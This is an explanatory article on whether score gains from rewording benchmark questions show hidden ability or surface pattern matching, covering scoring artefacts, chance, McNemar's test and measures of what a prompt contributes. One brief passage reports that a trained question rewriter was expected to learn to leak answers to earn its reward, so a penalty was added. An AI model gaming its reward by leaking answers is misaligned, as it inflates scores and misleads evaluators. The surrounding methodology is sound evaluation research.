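# Do Gains from Prompt Rewriting Show Latent Capability or Surface Pattern Matching?

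## What is prompt rewriting, and what can make a score rise?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and produces a likely continuation. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The text a user enters is the prompt, and if it contains a question, the continuation will usually be an answer. To measure how well a model does at arithmetic, law or chemistry, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Companies and public bodies rely on these scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument and names procurement among the decisions that good evaluation should inform.

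Prompt rewriting means changing the wording of a question before a model answers it. The rewriter is the person or model that rewords the question, and the solver is the model whose answers are scored. The same model can do both. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to reword each question and answer it within a single prompt. Rewriting often raises accuracy, sometimes by a lot. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini from 14 to 37 percent on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The solver may have had the ability all along but been hindered by the original wording. Or the new wording may merely resemble text the solver learned from, or the gain may have a more mundane cause.

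### How a gain is counted

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. After rewriting, the solver gets 12 questions right that it had got wrong, and gets 5 wrong that it had got right. Each of these 17 changes is a flip, and the gain is the net of the two kinds:

gain = (flips to right − flips to wrong) / number of questions

The gain here is 7 percentage points. It would be the same if seven answers had flipped from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or if 30 had flipped to right and 23 to wrong. The last case looks much less like a helpful clarification and much more like a solver whose answers change with any edit to the prompt.

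The subtraction also assumes that only the wording changed. A common way to break that assumption is to change the solving instruction too. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering, can raise accuracy by itself, so if a study adds it only to the rewritten questions, readers cannot tell which change raised the score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, avoided this by giving eight solvers the same chain-of-thought instruction with the original and every reworded version of a problem. They distinguish methods that improve how the model solves a problem (written reasoning, self-correction, search, tools such as a calculator) from methods that change only how the problem is stated.

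### Other ways of changing a prompt

Most benchmark prompts come from a template, which *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie et al., 2024) defines as a function with slots for text. A template might read "Answer the following question with a number", followed by a slot for the question. Rewriting changes the text that goes into the slot, while much of what people call prompt engineering changes the rest of the template.

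The simplest such change is to the general instruction. Adding "check your arithmetic" to the template affects every question on the benchmark in the same way, so it cannot clear up a confusion specific to one question. Another change is to put worked examples before the question, which researchers call few-shot prompting. Models often do better with examples, and researchers call this in-context learning, but Schulhoff and colleagues warn that the word "learn" is misleading. The examples may only specify the task, and the skill may already have been in the training data. With few-shot prompting, as with rewriting, an improvement after a prompt change need not mean that the model learned anything.

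In automatic prompt optimization, an algorithm improves the instruction. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) treats this as a search problem, in which a program proposes candidate prompts, tests them and adapts them according to the results. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) followed a typical procedure. The researchers ran a base prompt on a few dozen to 150 training examples, then gave a language model the prompt and the examples answered incorrectly, and the model proposed revised versions. They kept the version with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set, and after at most three rounds they tested the best prompt on new questions. This procedure produces one instruction for the whole task.

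A rewriter, by contrast, produces a new text for every question. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present this as the main difference between their method and prompt optimization. They trained a small model to reword each question as an explicit logical breakdown, then passed its rewrites to other models, including some that were not used in the training. They attribute the gains to latent reasoning that the original questions had not activated.

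Training a rewriter does bring back something of the search, though. In *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) the training reward for a rewrite is

r(x, x̃) = Acc(M(x̃), y*)

where x is the original question, x̃ the rewrite, M a solver whose weights stay fixed, and y* the correct answer. In words, the rewriter earns a reward when the solver gets the reworded question right. The prompt also instructs the rewriter not to solve the problem itself. But the reward is the same whether the rewrite removed a confusion, slipped in a hint or hit on a phrase that happens to suit this solver. A rewriter that gets better at earning it has become better at raising scores, and why the scores rise remains open.

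### One question, four rewrites

A prompt might read, "Dana wants 28 pens. A shop sells them in packs of 6 and packs of 10. What is the fewest packs she can buy?"

Suppose the answer key has 4, because three packs of 6 and one pack of 10 make exactly 28 pens. An answer of 3 is also reasonable, because three packs of 10 give Dana 30 pens, two more than she wants. The question is underspecified, meaning it has more than one reasonable reading, and the key accepts only one. Here are four ways to reword it.

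| Kind of rewrite | New wording |
|---|---|
| Resolving an ambiguity | Dana wants exactly 28 pens, with none left over. A shop sells them in packs of 6 and packs of 10. What is the fewest packs she can buy? |
| Stating a hidden constraint | Dana wants 28 pens. A shop sells them in packs of 6 and packs of 10, and never opens a pack to sell part of it. What is the fewest packs she can buy? |
| Splitting the task into steps | Dana wants 28 pens. A shop sells them in packs of 6 and packs of 10. First list the combinations of packs that would give her 28 pens. Then count the packs in each combination. Then report the smallest count. |
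| Changing only the style | A customer named Dana would like 28 pens. The retailer supplies them in packs of 6 and packs of 10. Determine the smallest number of packs that she can purchase. |

It isn't always obvious whether a rewritten question is still the same question. Zhang and colleagues set out conditions for a legal, or meaning-preserving, rewrite. It must keep the original's facts, relations, constraints, goal, required answer format and set of correct answers. The rewriter must also work from the question alone, without the answer key, and must not add intermediate results that can only be obtained by solving the problem.

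The change of style clearly preserves the meaning. So does the added constraint, since nearly every reader already assumed that packs stay shut. Zhang and colleagues allow a rewrite to split the problem into steps if it leaves the steps unanswered, reasoning that this only exposes an order of work already implicit in the problem. If 3 and 4 were both fair answers to the original, adding "exactly" rules one of them out and changes the task. It preserves the meaning only for someone who thought the question meant "exactly 28" from the start. The original wording doesn't indicate which reading is intended, so a rewriter that picks the one in the answer key has either guessed correctly or seen the key.

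### Seven sources of a gain

If the solver missed the original pen question but got one of the new versions right, at least seven things could explain the difference.

1. Scoring rules can reject a correct answer, so that "four packs" fails an automatic check for the digit 4 and a rewrite gains a point merely by drawing out the digit.
2. Chance and selection can produce a flip, because a solver may answer the same question differently on another try, and a researcher who tests several rewrites and keeps whichever succeeded collects the lucky ones.
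3. A repaired question has one defensible answer where the original had two, and a solver that answered 3 for a good reason now answers 4.
4. Answer leakage puts information from the correct answer or its solution into the rewrite, for instance a remark that Dana will need only one of the larger packs.
5. Reasoning done by the rewriter can spare the solver the hard part, as when a rewriter that has never seen the key turns the story into the equation 6a + 10b = 28.
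6. Familiar wording can trigger a learned association, because the new version looks like exercises in the training data, even if the solver would fail the same problem in an unfamiliar form.
7. A latent capability, an ability already in the solver's trained weights, can show itself once the wording that failed to bring it out is gone.

The first six are all plausible. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that much of the reported sensitivity of models to wording came from rigid scoring. Zhou and colleagues expected their rewriter to learn to leak answers, since leaking is an easy way to earn the reward, so they added a penalty for it during training.

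Even one small rewrite can raise a score in several ways at once. The stepwise version of the pen question was meant only to divide the work. But the phrase "combinations of packs that would give her 28 pens" favors the exact reading, so the rewrite also partly repairs the question, and the numbered steps may make it look more like a school exercise. Published gains can also have several sources. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which GPT-4's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 53.9 to 84.3 percent with special prompting and a tool for running code. We can't tell from those two figures alone how much of the 30-point gain came from the prompt and how much from the tool.

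The effects of rewriting can add up or cancel out. A rewrite might clear up an ambiguity in some questions and obscure a needed detail in others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. A gain of zero is therefore weak evidence that the solver had no hidden ability.

### Why the source matters

A low score can mean that a model lacks a skill or that the test measured the skill badly. If rewriting the prompt raises the score, the source of the gain helps to show which. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government-backed evaluators, notes that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Evaluators call the search for suitable conditions capability elicitation. NAAIMES warns that too little elicitation underestimates the model, and that elicitation fitted too closely to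 the test also gives a wrong estimate.

If rewriting brought out a latent capability, the original score was too low. If it leaked the answer, the original score may have been about right and the new one is inflated. If it repaired an unclear question, the benchmark was at fault, and the old score understated what the solver could do with a clear question. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their own results that some apparent capability gaps are "presentation gaps". The strength of that conclusion depends on how well the evidence rules out the other six sources of a higher score.

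Mistakes about what a score shows can spread into broader claims about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the test conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration. They examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that just over half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21 percent disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. When a paper omits such details, readers have little chance of telling a missing skill from an unsuitable prompt. Anwar and colleagues add that underestimating what a model can do also means misjudging its risks.

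The other practical issue is whether the gain will carry over to other questions. Repairing flawed questions helps only on questions that have the flaw. A gain from leaked answers won't carry over, because outside a benchmark nobody has the answer in advance. If the rewriter did the reasoning, the gain can persist as long as the rewriter stays in the system, but the ability belongs to the rewriter and solver together, so a buyer who takes the solver alone will not get it.

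Familiar wording helps only when the model has seen similar wording before. Anwar and colleagues cite a suggestive result about familiar questions rather than familiar wording. GPT-4 did better on the more popular programming and mathematics problems from two websites if the problems dated from before its training cutoff, but this relation disappeared for later problems. A latent capability should also work on less familiar problems, so a model that can work out the pen problem should be able to solve one about 44 bolts in boxes of 8 and 12, in more than one wording.

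## How does a latent capability differ from surface pattern matching?

Calling an ability latent means claiming that a model can do something it has just failed to do. Linguists have long made similar claims about people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. People who know their grammar still make false starts and change course mid-sentence when they talk. Chomsky held that performance directly reflects competence only in an ideal speaker, free from memory limits, distraction and slips. Linguists studying real speakers have to infer the underlying rules from behavior that many other things also influence.

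Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. Systems that approach human accuracy on a task also make mistakes that look very strange to a person. Firestone asked when such mistakes reveal a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial. People and machines often take the same test under different conditions, which complicates the comparison.

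Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a case of this. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

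### Success and failure as evidence

Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge," which is awkward to apply to a language model. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can be good without competence, as when a student cheats, or poor despite it, as when a student panics.

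Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers look for a trick or a memorized answer when a language model succeeds, but tend to take its failures at face value. Failures can have causes outside the ability being tested, and Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds.

A test can hide a capability by requiring another one as well. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English requires it to judge grammar as well as follow it, and Hu and Frank found that models often look more competent when researchers directly compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences.

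Too little computation can also hide a capability. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the user allows before it answers. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favored "glow sticks".

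The remaining kind is interference inside the model. A small network trained on clock arithmetic can learn a general method of adding while the answers it memorized earlier still interfere with that method's results.

One objection to distinguishing competence from performance is that someone convinced a model can do chemistry could blame every wrong answer on the wording, since there will always be another wording to try. If the distinction can be used to excuse any failure, we learn nothing from it about what a model can do.

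Anyone who excuses a model's failure has to identify an obstacle and predict what happens when it is removed. Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle lower performance, which an experiment can check, and that it be conceptually independent of the ability in question. If accuracy stays the same once the obstacle is gone, the excuse has failed.

A dispute about analogy puzzles shows how this works. In a typical puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to say what MNO becomes. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, found that performance fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a rearranged alphabet requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If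 they are right, the models should recover when given a counting tool. The condition of independence is harder to settle, because a critic could argue that working with an unfamiliar sequence is part of reasoning by analogy.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, treat the question as a search for the best explanation. If a model has a capability, it should succeed on every type of task for which that capability is enough. A failure on such a task should therefore lower our confidence that the model has the capability, unless another explanation is at least as good. Models' well-known trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" has such an explanation. Models receive text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, so the failure is better explained by their lack of direct access to the letters than by poor reasoning.

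People have lapses like this too. Many will say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, though the biblical story is about Noah, and early or small language models often gave the same answer. The models were probably matching the question to a familiar pattern, but people who make this mistake may still know Moses from Noah. But Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and scores at chance on everyone else's. Cheating or memorized answers explain those scores better than an ability to do arithmetic. Someone who claims that a model has a latent capability, but needs a new obstacle to explain each failure, is in much the same position as someone defending that student.

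### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a solver missed the question about Dana's 28 pens and got it right after a rewrite. Latent capability and surface pattern matching can both explain the improvement, but they predict different results afterward.

| Test | If the gain shows a latent capability | If the gain shows surface pattern matching |
|---|---|---|
| **New wordings:** replace "with none left over" by "so that she uses every pen she pays for" | Most wordings that clear up the same confusion help about equally | The gain depends on particular phrases or a particular format |
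| **New items:** ask about 44 bolts in boxes of 8 and 12 | The gain carries over to other numbers and objects | The gain shrinks as the items look less like familiar exercises |
| **Harder items:** use three pack sizes, or a much larger total | Accuracy falls gradually, and more room to reason helps | Accuracy drops sharply where the familiar form ends |
| **Misleading cues:** ask for the *most* packs that make exactly 60 pens from packs of 6 and 10 | The solver usually answers 10, which is correct | The solver often answers 6, the *fewest* packs, because exercises of this type usually ask for the fewest |

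Neither hypothesis requires a perfect score. A capable solver may sometimes fall for a misleading cue, as people do when asked how many animals Moses took on the ark, and it may run out of computation on a hard item. The important measure is the difference in accuracy between conditions. A five-point drop after a wording change means little if accuracy also varies by five points between identical runs.

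Results can also be mixed. A solver might handle bolts, larger totals and a third pack size, but only when the question contains the phrase "with none left over". Here a surface feature triggers a general method. An experimenter can test how narrow the trigger is by changing the wording, and how general the method is by changing the items. If they change both at once and the gain vanishes, they can't tell whether the trigger or the method was narrow.

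The tests provide evidence about the solver only if the rewrites leave the hard part of each question to it. If the rewriter turned every new question into an equation, the combined system could pass all four tests with the solver doing only arithmetic.

### A prompt can contain the method

Success on some prompt doesn't by itself show that a model has a capability, because the prompt can state the method. For the pen question, a prompt could tell the model to subtract 0, 10 and 20 from 28 in turn, see which remainder divides evenly by 6, and count the packs. A model that follows these steps has shown that it can subtract, divide and add, but not that it could have found the method itself.

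Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting can be Turing-complete. This means that a single transformer with fixed weights, the type of neural network behind most large language models, can compute any function a computer program can, given the right prompt. They built this transformer by hand rather than training it. The prompt encodes a program as a list of simple instructions, such as moving along a tape of zeros and ones, writing a digit, jumping to another instruction or halting. The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and records its progress in a written chain of thought.

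The proof rules out some simple explanations. A finite transformer can't have memorized every function, because there are infinitely many. The prompt can't list the answers, because there can be infinitely many inputs. However, the proof requires chain-of-thought steps and assumes exact arithmetic.

Under the "some prompt" definition, this transformer already has every ability that a computer could have. It can sort lists, play chess and file tax returns if the prompt contains a program for the task. It is more natural to say that it has one ability, executing programs, and that whoever writes the prompt supplies the programs.

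Hsu and Lai reached an even stranger result with a network that had learned nothing. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, took a transformer with a single attention layer, the part that combines information from different positions in the input, and filled it with random numbers in place of trained weights. They proved that a suitable prompt almost surely makes it approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions. Their prompts are soft prompts, lists of numbers inserted directly into the network's input, and no typed text could do the same job. The prompted network imitates a standard statistical estimate:

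f̂(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ(x), with wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Here x is the new input, the xᵢ are sample points, the yᵢ are the function's values at those points (possibly with some noise), and h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The network predicts an average of the known answers, weighted toward the points nearest x. The prompt supplies those answers, and the network averages them. Training hasn't put any ability into the network's weights, so success with *some* prompt can't by itself show a latent ability.

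In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that an ordinary-text prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the average quality of a long answer, because its influence fades as the output goes on. There are also fewer short prompts than possible long answers, so no short prompt can produce some of those answers. When a prompt is far too long, the question has so little influence that the transformer gives practically the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. Some transformers avoid both problems when the prompt's length stays in proportion to the answer's. Yu and colleagues see no conflict with the universality results, since those rely on soft prompts or specially constructed transformers.

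These limits don't rescue the "some prompt" definition, because plenty of room remains between too short and too long. More useful is a result about whether success on a sample of questions will carry over to others from the same source. For prompts of at most L tokens, Yu and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ,

gap ≤ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √N

where the gap is the difference between the success rate on the sample and the success rate on all such questions, T is the size of the vocabulary and N is the number of questions in the sample. The sample has to grow at least in proportion to the prompt. If the prompt is long enough compared with the sample, there are cases where it works on the sampled questions and almost nowhere else.

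The formula gives a very weak guarantee in practice. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95 percent confidence, it takes nearly 890,000 questions to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points. The formula also covers only a single prompt shared by all the questions, so it doesn't apply to a rewriter's output.

### Measuring what the prompt supplies

A better definition would limit how much of the work the prompt may do, which requires some way of measuring it. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, measures a prompt's contribution in bits. For a model that answers at once,

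value = log₂ [P(answer with the prompt) / P(answer without it)]

so each bit doubles the probability of the answer. The same formula can compare a rewrite with the original question. A rewrite that raises the probability of the right answer from 5 to 80 percent is worth 4 bits.

Models that reason before answering complicate this, because a hint may only save them time. Pass therefore lets the model without the hint think for longer, but counts the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens against it. A hint worth b bits then means that the model typically needs 2ᵇ times as many tokens to reproduce the answer without it. If the model can reach the same answer alone by thinking longer, the capability was already latent and the hint sped it up.

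Pass tried the measure on twelve grade-school arithmetic problems. A small reasoning model attempted each problem 64 times with a hint, which was the first step of a correct solution, and 64 times without it. On six problems the hint had positive value at all three points of the distribution that Pass marked. In five of those six, the hint at first made the right answer less likely and helped only once the model had some time to think. On the other six problems the effect ranged from harmful to negligible or mixed. For several problems, the benefit almost vanished when Pass reduced the penalty for thinking, as one would expect if the hint mainly saved time. Twelve problems are only an illustration, but they show that a correct piece of the solution can be useless to a particular solver.

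Bits measure how much a prompt helped, but not what kind of help it gave. In Pass's example, a prompt that contains a random string gets credit for nearly all the information in the string, although the string is worthless. Benchmarks have the reverse problem, because their answers are often so short that giving one away supplies few bits. If the answer to the pen question is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 16, naming it supplies 4 bits. The rewrite in the earlier example was also worth exactly 4 bits, though it might only have cleared up a confusion.

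Counting bits becomes more informative when one prompt serves many questions. The answer key for a thousand questions, each with 16 equally likely answers, takes 4,000 bits. A single instruction of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry at most about 310 bits, so it can't contain the key. If that instruction takes a solver from chance to near-perfect accuracy on all the questions, most of what produces the answers must come from the solver and the questions themselves. If each question has its own rewrite, however, the rewrites could pass on every answer using only 4 bits each.

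Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use similar reasoning for fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it on examples. They want to tell the eliciting of an old ability from the teaching of a new one, and they note that before fine-tuning the two cases can look identical. A model with a latent ability and a model with none may both score zero. Their measure adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model predicted each answer when it first met it than the finished model does on new examples:

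EDL = Σᵢ [loss on example i before training on it − final test loss]

The result estimates how much usable information the model took in from the training data. If a small amount produces a broad improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already. Prompt rewriting doesn't change the weights, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but we can still compare how much information the rewrite adds with how broadly the model improves.

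Experimenters can also vary the information in the prompt. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, tests a model on a task with no intermediate results supplied, with correct results from the preceding steps, and with corrupted versions of those results. For the pen question, the supplied step could be the equation 6a + 10b = 28. A model that succeeds only with the equation can finish the problem but not set it up. If a false equation such as 6a + 10b = 38 leads it to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise get right, it relied on the supplied equation over its own reading of the problem.

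### A difference of degree

It is a problem to treat latent capability and surface pattern matching as opposites, because everything in a model's trained weights came from training, including whatever it uses to do arithmetic. If having only learned a pattern ruled out having an ability, no language model could have any abilities. An ability may consist of a learned pattern that is broad enough.

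Three solvers could each have learned something different about packs of pens. The first has memorized that the answer to Dana's question is 4. The second takes as many of the largest packs as will fit, then does the same with the next size down. The third checks every combination. The first solver is right about the 28 pens but has no answer for the 44 bolts. The second gets the bolts right, with three boxes of 12 and one of 8, but fails on the pens, because two packs of 10 leave 8 pens and packs of 6 can't supply exactly 8. If Dana wants 12 pens and the packs hold 1, 6 or 10, the second solver buys three packs where two packs of 6 would do. Only the third solver gets all of these right.

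The largest-first rule is more than an association with wording, since it works for pens, bolts and eggs in any phrasing, but it falls short of an ability to solve pack problems. The bolt question can't distinguish this rule from a complete method, so it is a weaker test of whether a solver can do the pen problem than it seemed.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish competence from pattern matching by how well a method generalizes. A giant lookup table of sums isn't competent at addition because it can't handle new cases, while a network that has learned a general method is competent even if no human adds that way. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, turn this idea into a score anywhere from 0 to 1. They list the properties that should determine the answer and those that only tend to occur with it. In "the chickens cross the road", the verb should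 depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, and adding a descriptive phrase after "chickens" should make no difference. They then alter a model's internal representation of each property and measure how often its answers change when they should and stay the same otherwise. They expect models with higher scores to handle unfamiliar data better.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly proposes that a capability is a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. Under this definition, neither a single answer nor an overall benchmark score can establish a capability.

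A single model can also contain more than one of the three pack solvers. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Zhong and colleagues on networks that had fully learned clock arithmetic but still contained several methods, which could interfere with each other. If something similar happens in large language models, the original pen question might trigger a memorized answer while the rewrite triggers a general method. The gain would then depend on surface form, because the wording determines which method runs, but it would also reveal a real ability.

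Even if the distinction is one of degree, it matters because a buyer or a safety evaluator needs to know how widely a gain will generalize. But the claim that a rewrite revealed a latent capability is incomplete without a description of what the capability covers. For the largest-first solver, an accurate claim would be that it can fill an order from two pack sizes whenever the smaller packs can exactly fill what remains after it has used as many larger packs as possible.

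## How much of a gain can scoring rules and chance produce?

Rigid scoring and chance, two of the seven possible sources of a gain, can each add tens of points to a score even if the rewrite doesn't make the solver any better at answering the questions.

### Scoring the form of an answer

Sensitivity to wording once looked like a basic weakness of language models. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected about 5,000 rewordings of task instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Sometimes a model ranked best in a group under one wording and worst under another with the same meaning. On BIG-bench tasks, however, they gave credit only when a model's output matched the expected text exactly, a rule they called "somewhat strict" but fair.

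Hua and colleagues suspected that rules like this caused much of the variation. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, putting each question into 12 templates. The templates varied the instruction, the labels on the answer options and the required reply format, but not the question itself. Hua and colleagues then scored the results in two ways. The first used conventional methods, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options or extracted an answer from its text by fixed rules. The second used a separate language model as a judge, to check whether the response meant the same thing as the correct answer, given the question.

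On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under conventional scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Someone who used conventional scoring and switched from the worst template to the best would have reported a gain of 65 points, with almost no change in how often the judge scored the model's answers as correct. Among four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

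A scoring rule can work well without a language model. On the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used rules that simplify expressions and recognize equivalent forms, and the scores were about as stable as those from the language-model judge. By contrast, the conventional score for NarrativeQA, a reading comprehension test, counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the correct answer is "50 years".

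But Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and wording still mattered for individual questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma-2's answers got the same verdict under every template for only 52 percent of the questions. On the rest, Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others, and a rigid scoring program can't be the reason because people graded the answers.

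But agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard. If a solver guessed afresh among four options each time, its 12 answers would be all correct or all incorrect on only about 3 percent of questions, so guessing on hard questions could account for much of the disagreement.

### Running out of room to answer

Most experiments limit response length, which can distort a comparison between prompts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, asked whether a prompt that improves on one measure gets worse on others. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and tests before the main runs. They first prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 to reply with only a JSON object (a structured data format), cite its sources, keep the answer to 20 words and say so if the supplied text didn't contain the answer. Three automatic optimizers then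 rewrote the prompt to raise a single score, the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key.

On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages, the three optimizers raised accuracy from 19 percent to between 41 and 54 percent. They also raised violations of the citation rule by a net 11 to 42 percentage points, and all three met the preregistered criterion for harm. Random variation between runs couldn't explain the increase in violations, since a second run of the initial prompt produced new violations on at most 0.7 percent of questions.

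Han and Kim then found that the optimized prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object. Because the experiment cut off every response at 200 tokens, between 14 and 47 percent of the responses ended before giving an answer. The scoring program counted each of these as a violation of every content requirement, and they made up 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and reran the same prompts, every response contained an answer, and the net change in violations of the content requirements was between −3.6 and +0.5 points.

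The token limit also affected the gain in accuracy. With the same prompts from MIPROv2, the gain over the initial prompt was 21 points at 200 tokens and 45 points at 1,024, and MIPROv2 went from the weakest of the three optimizers to the strongest. Han and Kim didn't test written reasoning separately, so we can't tell how much of the 45 points came from letting the model reason first and how much from other changes to the prompt.

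Han and Kim looked for this explanation only after seeing the results, and only HotpotQA showed a large effect. But they tested it by changing only the limit, which makes it more convincing than most after-the-fact explanations. Readers could not have detected the problem from the accuracy figures alone, so Han and Kim recommend reporting how many responses were cut off or unreadable.

### Flips and McNemar's test

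Fair scoring and enough room to answer still leave chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides it into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another try, and data variance because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. Researchers often reduce prediction variance by setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but this doesn't reduce data variance. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, the second isn't reliably better, because the first could easily have scored higher on another 100 questions.

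Testing both wordings on the same questions, known as pairing, makes the comparison less noisy because a hard question lowers both scores. Wang considers two models with accuracies near 50 percent on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. If the analysis ignores the pairing, a difference between their scores must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Accounting for pairing lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. A 7-point gain from a single run on a benchmark of that size could therefore be due to chance, even with pairing.

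McNemar's test is a standard way to analyze paired results. Take the earlier example of 100 questions, in which rewriting flipped 12 answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The full results might look like this:

| | Right after rewriting | Wrong after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 48 | 5 |
| **Wrong before** | 12 | 35 |

Accuracy rose from 53 to 60 percent. The test ignores the 83 questions whose result stayed the same, since they carry no information about which wording is better. It then asks how often 17 flips would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5 if each flip were equally likely to go either way:

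p = 2 × [C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.14

Here C(17,12) is the number of ways to choose which 12 of the 17 flips go from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in seven, so the 7-point gain is weak evidence that the rewrites helped. If the same gain came from seven flips from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, p would be 0.016. With 30 flips from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, p would be 0.41.

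When there are many flips, an approximation is easier to compute. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p below 0.05, but 30 and 23 flips give only 0.68. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact calculation below 25 flips and the approximation above that.

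Published gains are often the net result of flips in both directions, from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise the prompts of two smaller OpenAI models on five benchmarks, then counted the flips on test questions that GPT-5 had not seen. In five of the nine combinations they reported, the number of flips was at least five times the net change. The table gives six of the nine, with p-values calculated from the published counts using McNemar's exact test.

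| Benchmark and solver | Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA (removing private details), GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +26.3 | 0.002 |
| IFBench (following instructions), GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +23.8 | 0.013 |
| MMLU (exam questions), GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +2.3 | 0.11 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +2.0 | 0.34 |
| Hearsay (a legal rule), GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +2.0 | 1.00 |
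| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −2.0 | 1.00 |

The other three combinations all have p-values above 0.3. So test accuracy rose in seven of the nine combinations, but only two of the gains were larger than chance would easily produce. The other revisions may still have helped, since a test with 30 to 50 questions will miss all but large effects. A small p-value also doesn't show what caused a gain. If a rewrite merely suits a rigid scoring rule, many answers can change from being marked wrong to being marked right, with none changing the other way, and McNemar's test will then give a small p-value.

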